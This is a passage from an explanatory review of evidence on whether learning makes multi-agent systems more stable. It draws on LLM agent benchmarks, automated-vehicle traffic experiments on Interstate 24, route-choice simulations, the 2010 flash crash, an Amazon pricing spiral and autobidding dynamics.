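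*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found the opposite in teams that write software. Separate memories for each role worked better than a shared one, because lessons from one job could mislead an agent doing another. The agents in these teams could already exchange information about the current task, so a shared memory had less to add.

Remembering which other agents are useful may not make an agent more accurate, since it can consult the right one and still fail to use the reply. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), six agents each held one passage of text, and only two passages contained evidence for the answer. Memory of past tasks changed whom the agents consulted but produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

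### Sharing a limited resource

Memory barely helped agents that had to compete for resources at the same time. *DPBench* (2026) tested five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that could block one another completely. This happened in 90 per cent of runs without memory, 85 per cent when the agents remembered three steps, and 90 per cent when they remembered five. Each group had only 20 or 30 runs, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

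Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, switched learning on and off in groups of seven very small language models. In each round, an agent either tried to use a resource with room for $C$ agents or held back. Its model read the recent levels of demand and estimated the probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$ that the next level would fit. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

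$$p_{\text{eff}} = p\,p_{\text{LLM}} + (1-p)(1-p_{\text{LLM}})$$

An agent with $p = 1$ follows its model's forecast, and one with $p = 0$ does the opposite. Learning adjusted $p$ but not the weights.

Johnson found that learning and a mixture of models increased overload when the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, but brought it close to zero when there was room for more. With room for only one agent ($C = 1$), a version that also let agents form groups overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. The simplest fixed agents, which try to use the resource with probability $C/7$, would overload it in about 26 per cent.

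This comparison favours the fixed agents, because setting their probability at $C/7$ requires knowing the capacity, which the learners were not told. Johnson also tested fixed agents built on different models, but they all had $p = 1$, while the learners started with values spread from 0 to 1, so some of the difference between these two groups may come from the starting values rather than from learning.

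### A server that comes back

Experiments on recovery usually leave learning out, and neither of the two results below depends on agents that learn. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that groups of people withstood and recovered from disruption better than groups of language-model agents, and that the agents did better when they could talk. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams with more agents and more links between those agents cope better with random agent failures.

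*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) comes closer to testing whether learning makes multi-agent systems more robust. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to finish one job, using either of two servers. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could process six jobs a round, but the official status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. Each agent remembered its own attempts. Some groups also saw how many requests each server had received and completed in the previous round.

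Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 19.8 per cent of deadlines with this shared experience and 74 per cent without it. In nine of the 12 groups that saw the counts, an agent succeeded at server A early enough for the others to find out. No group without the counts tried server A while it was working but still listed as down.

When both servers worked throughout, groups that could see the same counts took longer to finish than groups that could not. The agents were this time built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and all 16 in each group first chose A. The ten whose jobs failed saw that B was idle and all moved there, and the eight still waiting after that round all returned to A. They needed four rounds for work that a good split would have finished in two.

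A fixed instruction could replace much of the learning. Ezaki and colleagues added a 69-word instruction saying that server A might recover, but not when. In one set of runs, this cut the share of deadlines Luna missed from 60.9 to 6.8 per cent, while a reminder of existing rules cut it only to 51.6 per cent. But the instruction's writer had to know how the server could recover.

Once agents learned that server A was working, too many of them chose it. In one test, nine jobs remained and the servers had room for eight. All nine Haiku agents chose A, so only six jobs were completed and server B was unused. Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without explaining what they were for. With two other models, groups whose members had different numbers spread out more and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. Each server's overall share of the requests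 barely changed, but the agents no longer all chose the same server at once.

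## Evidence from road traffic and automated trading

Few records of real roads and markets include a comparable run in which the agents did not learn, and in some of the best-known cases they were probably not learning.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly makes the driver behind brake harder, and the disturbance travels backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24, near Nashville, to damp these waves. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes a two-layer system in which a central server suggested speeds for each part of the road and a controller in each car decided how to act on them.

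Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train one of these controllers in simulation (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). The first simulated car replayed a speed recording from the same highway, and the controlled car followed, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The controller could change only the cruise control's maximum speed and its gap to the car in front.

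What the controller earned reward for mattered a great deal. The first version counted only the controlled car's own fuel, and it opened huge gaps and crashed. The second added a penalty for bad gaps, but even when the controlled car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third also counted the fuel of the 24 cars behind. The crashes stopped, and the group travelled about 20 per cent further per gallon. (This version also looked further ahead and observed the recent speeds of the car in front, so the new reward may not deserve all the credit.)

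The cars were fixed agents on the road. Jang and colleagues loaded the finished neural network into each car and describe no further training. However, the engineers kept changing the software around the network. They repaired a fault that made some eastbound cars register as westbound, and they sped up a server that had responded slowly or not at all. Any improvement from one day to the next could therefore have come from these changes.

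Cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. Jang and colleagues could not observe the same mornings without the controlled cars, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled car, and vehicles there burned less fuel per second.

They also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic on the Friday. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This measure grows with the square of the area that the data cover on a plot of speed against acceleration, so the area was about 16 per cent smaller for the closer vehicles.

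The fuel result is harder to interpret. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. Traffic conditions may have differed between the two groups of vehicles. Comparing whole days doesn't solve the problem, because the only day without automated cars had bad weather. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their 9 per cent figure for energy savings comes from simulation.

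The test measured something close to dynamic stability, since the aim was to stop small disturbances from growing. It suggests agents trained in advance can steady real traffic, but provides no evidence about agents that learn while driving.

### Trained controllers and hand-written ones

A car can damp a traffic wave by following a hand-written rule, without any training. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove round a circular track until waves formed. One car then switched to a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper, and the variance of speeds fell by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent. In the Nashville test, one of the 100 cars used a hand-designed controller, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that this car dissipated a wave in open traffic.

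Jang and colleagues compared both kinds of controller in simulations where automated cars made up 4 per cent of traffic. The table gives average miles per gallon. The ranges cover two versions of the program that suggested speeds.

| | Stop-and-go wave | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| No automated cars | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Best hand-designed controller | 43.2–44.6 | 35.0–35.3 |
| Trained controller used on the road | 46.0–49.2 | 34.6 |

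The trained controller was clearly better at handling the wave and slightly worse at the bottleneck. The network that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter, so the designers had to add a rule that switched to a second trained network above 60 miles an hour.

In another simulation, researchers trained a controller only on traffic in which a tenth of the cars were automated and the traffic ahead moved at 5 metres per second, then tested it with the traffic ahead moving at other speeds. It saved about as much fuel as FollowerStopper, even though FollowerStopper was given the correct speed and the trained controller was not. This is fairly good evidence that training can produce a robust fixed policy, at least when the new conditions resemble the training conditions.

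### Cars that learn their routes

Simulations of route choice come closer to testing learning during use. In *RouteRL* (2025), simulated human drivers spend 100 days learning which routes suit them. Some of them then switch to automated cars, which start learning new routes by reinforcement learning.

In a simulated road network based on Cologne, introducing automated cars changed human drivers' decisions and could lengthen their trips. In a simulation based on Manhattan, the automated cars had shorter average trips than the human drivers whatever goal the experimenters gave them. Neither result shows that traffic as a whole improved. An automated car can do better than its neighbours by taking road space from them, so a company that measured only its own cars would miss any delays they caused other drivers.

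The goals also vary. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) rewards some cars for shortening their own trips and others for delaying everyone else. Both kinds learn, so a finding about learning cars depends on what their designers rewarded.

The cars may also take a long time to settle on routes. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, found that even in trivial cases, standard learning algorithms often failed to reach the best solution or needed long training. Central control helped in some cases but would require travellers to reveal their destinations.

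Training the cars in advance is harder for route choice than for wave damping. Jang and colleagues could replay speeds recorded on the highway where they planned to drive. Psarou and colleagues point out that there are no accurate models of how people choose routes, so training in simulation cannot be enough. But training on real streets would expose a city to the cars' mistakes, and human drivers would change their routes in response.

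One remedy is to reward each car partly for its effect on other drivers. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games* (2025) tests this on a network with two routes, one slightly shorter and the other with right of way where they meet. The change in reward can help the learning algorithms converge.

The earlier example of the direct road and the bypass shows why such a reward can also improve the outcome. If a share $x$ of drivers use the direct road, each spends $60x$ minutes there, and one more driver delays the others by a total of $60x$ minutes. A car that counts both its own travel time and the delay it causes compares $120x$ minutes with the bypass's 60, so traffic balances when half the cars take each route, which is the split a planner would choose.

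But the same reward could make some learners less stable. On the two undamaged bridges, counting the delay to others doubles the difference in reward between the routes, which doubles the drivers' combined response $k$. At a learning rate of 0.05, that would raise $k$ from about 1.5 to 3, above the limit of 2. The designer would have to lower the learning rate to compensate. The reward probably helps when cars struggle to work out which actions caused a delay, and hurts when they already overreact.

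In these simulations, the automated cars are both the learners and the disturbance, so comparing traffic before and after they arrive measures the effect of introducing them, including the effect of any new goals. Testing the effect of learning during use would require closing a road after training and comparing cars that keep learning with copies that do not.

### The flash crash

Failures in automated trading have been more dramatic than those in road traffic. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down over 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the episode that September.

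They traced much of the fall to a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that aimed to sell contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume that the selling program was tracking. If volume rises from 20,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume raises its sales from 1,800 to 4,500 a minute, even if nobody new wants to buy.

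A five-second halt to all E-mini trading helped stop the fall. Pauses by single firms had a worse effect in the market for individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, which protected each firm but removed buyers that the market needed, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with software that placed large sell orders he did not intend to complete. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

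Hammond and colleagues warn that tolerable errors can compound in a network of agents, and they cite the study by Kirilenko and colleagues as support. The crash reasonably supports that warning, but it is weak evidence about learning. The selling program followed a fixed rule. The regulators did not establish that the other programs were changing their policies, and the trading pattern that Kirilenko and colleagues found gives no sign that they were. The crash also lasted only minutes, which would have left little time to learn from it.

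The regulators' report compares the sale on the day of the crash with a similarly large one that the same investor had made within the previous year. The earlier sale used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. Its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on the day of the crash. Market conditions differed, so this is not a controlled test, but a rule that responded to price could have slowed the selling as the price fell.

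### A textbook for $24 million

Simple fixed rules can also produce runaway prices without any outside shock. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology textbook. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules that the sellers' programs appeared to use.

Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheaper offer. The other program then set its own price at about 1.2706 times the first. If $p_n$ is the higher price on day $n$, then

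$$p_{n+1} = 1.2706 \times 0.9983 \times p_n \approx 1.268\,p_n$$

The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a book that costs $135 reaches $23.7 million in 51 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The cheaper seller then cut its price to $106.23, and the other soon cut its own to $134.97.

Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not own the book and planned to buy it from the other seller if an order came in. If he was right, each rule made sense by itself. Together, the rules had no stable price above zero unless the product of their two multipliers was exactly 1. If the product had been slightly below 1, the price would have fallen towards zero.

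Neither program appears to have learned, so learning was probably not the cause of the result. A program that took its sales into account might have stopped much earlier, though a specialised textbook may sell so rarely that several weeks without a sale are weak evidence that the price is too high. A maximum price would have been simpler and more reliable. Like Itkin's threshold agents, the two programs show that fixed agents are not a safe default.

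### Bidders that chase a target

Online advertising is a better place to look for learning in markets because automated bidders are designed to adjust their bids to past results. In the study of German petrol stations, the presence of pricing software could only be inferred. If an advertiser asks for at least two dollars of sales per dollar spent, for example, the bidder raises its bids while results are above this target and lowers them when they fall below it.

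*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows that automated bidders in second-price auctions need not settle at an equilibrium. Some of the systems studied had two stable outcomes, and the starting bids determined which one they reached. Others cycled regularly or followed patterns that nearly repeated but never exactly did.

This happens partly because the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so a losing bidder that raises its bids also raises the winner's costs. The winner then falls below its target and lowers its own bids. If two bidders do this to each other, one may end up bidding high and the other low.

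With three bidders in a ring, the effect can go round and round. Suppose bidder 1 raises bidder 2's costs, bidder 2 raises bidder 3's, and bidder 3 raises bidder 1's. Let $u_i$ be how far bidder $i$'s bids are above their balanced level. Close to that balance, a simple model is

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = -a\,u_1 - b\,u_3, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = -a\,u_2 - b\,u_1, \qquad \frac{du_3}{dt} = -a\,u_3 - b\,u_2$$

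Here $a$ is how strongly bidders correct their own excesses and $b$ is how strongly they react to the rival who sets their prices. If $b$ is more than twice $a$, small disturbances grow into swings. If all the bidders learn at half the speed, $a$ and $b$ both halve, so the swings still grow, but more slowly, as in matching pennies.

Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that networks of automated bidders can behave like linear dynamical systems and like the logic gates used to build computers. It therefore seems unlikely that a simple test could predict the behaviour of every such market. Their results come from theory and simulation, so they do not show how often real advertising markets behave this way.

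The market may still perform tolerably while the bids keep moving. In *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues (2023) designed a learning method for bidders with budgets and targets of this kind. They proved that when all the bidders use it, the expected value of the allocation, adjusted for what each bidder can afford, is at least half of the best possible, whether or not the bids converge. The guarantee is for this method and does not cover every bidder that pursues a target. Like the earlier guarantees, it does not compare learning agents with fixed ones.

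### Buyers that leave together

AI agents that buy services for their users could bring the crowded-bridge problem to many more markets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical scenario in which buyer agents switch providers together.

A small example shows how such a switch could spread. Suppose 900 agents divide equally between four providers, each of which can serve 300. If one provider fails and its 225 agents spread evenly across the other three, each gains 75 and is exactly full. If they all choose the same provider, it has 450. If that provider fails under the load and all its agents move together, the third provider has 675, and if the third also fails, the fourth has all 900.

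A fixed rule such as "use the cheapest provider that is working" would be enough to send all the agents to the same provider. Learning could make this crowding worse if the agents shared their experiences and drew the same conclusion at the same time. It could also reduce crowding if some agents learned to avoid the provider that the others were about to choose.

Who can prevent the rush depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems whose members agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single owner could assign its agents to different providers in advance. Organisations with common rules could agree to switch at different times. In an open environment, a provider can limit how many new customers it accepts at once, but it cannot make those it turns away spread out.
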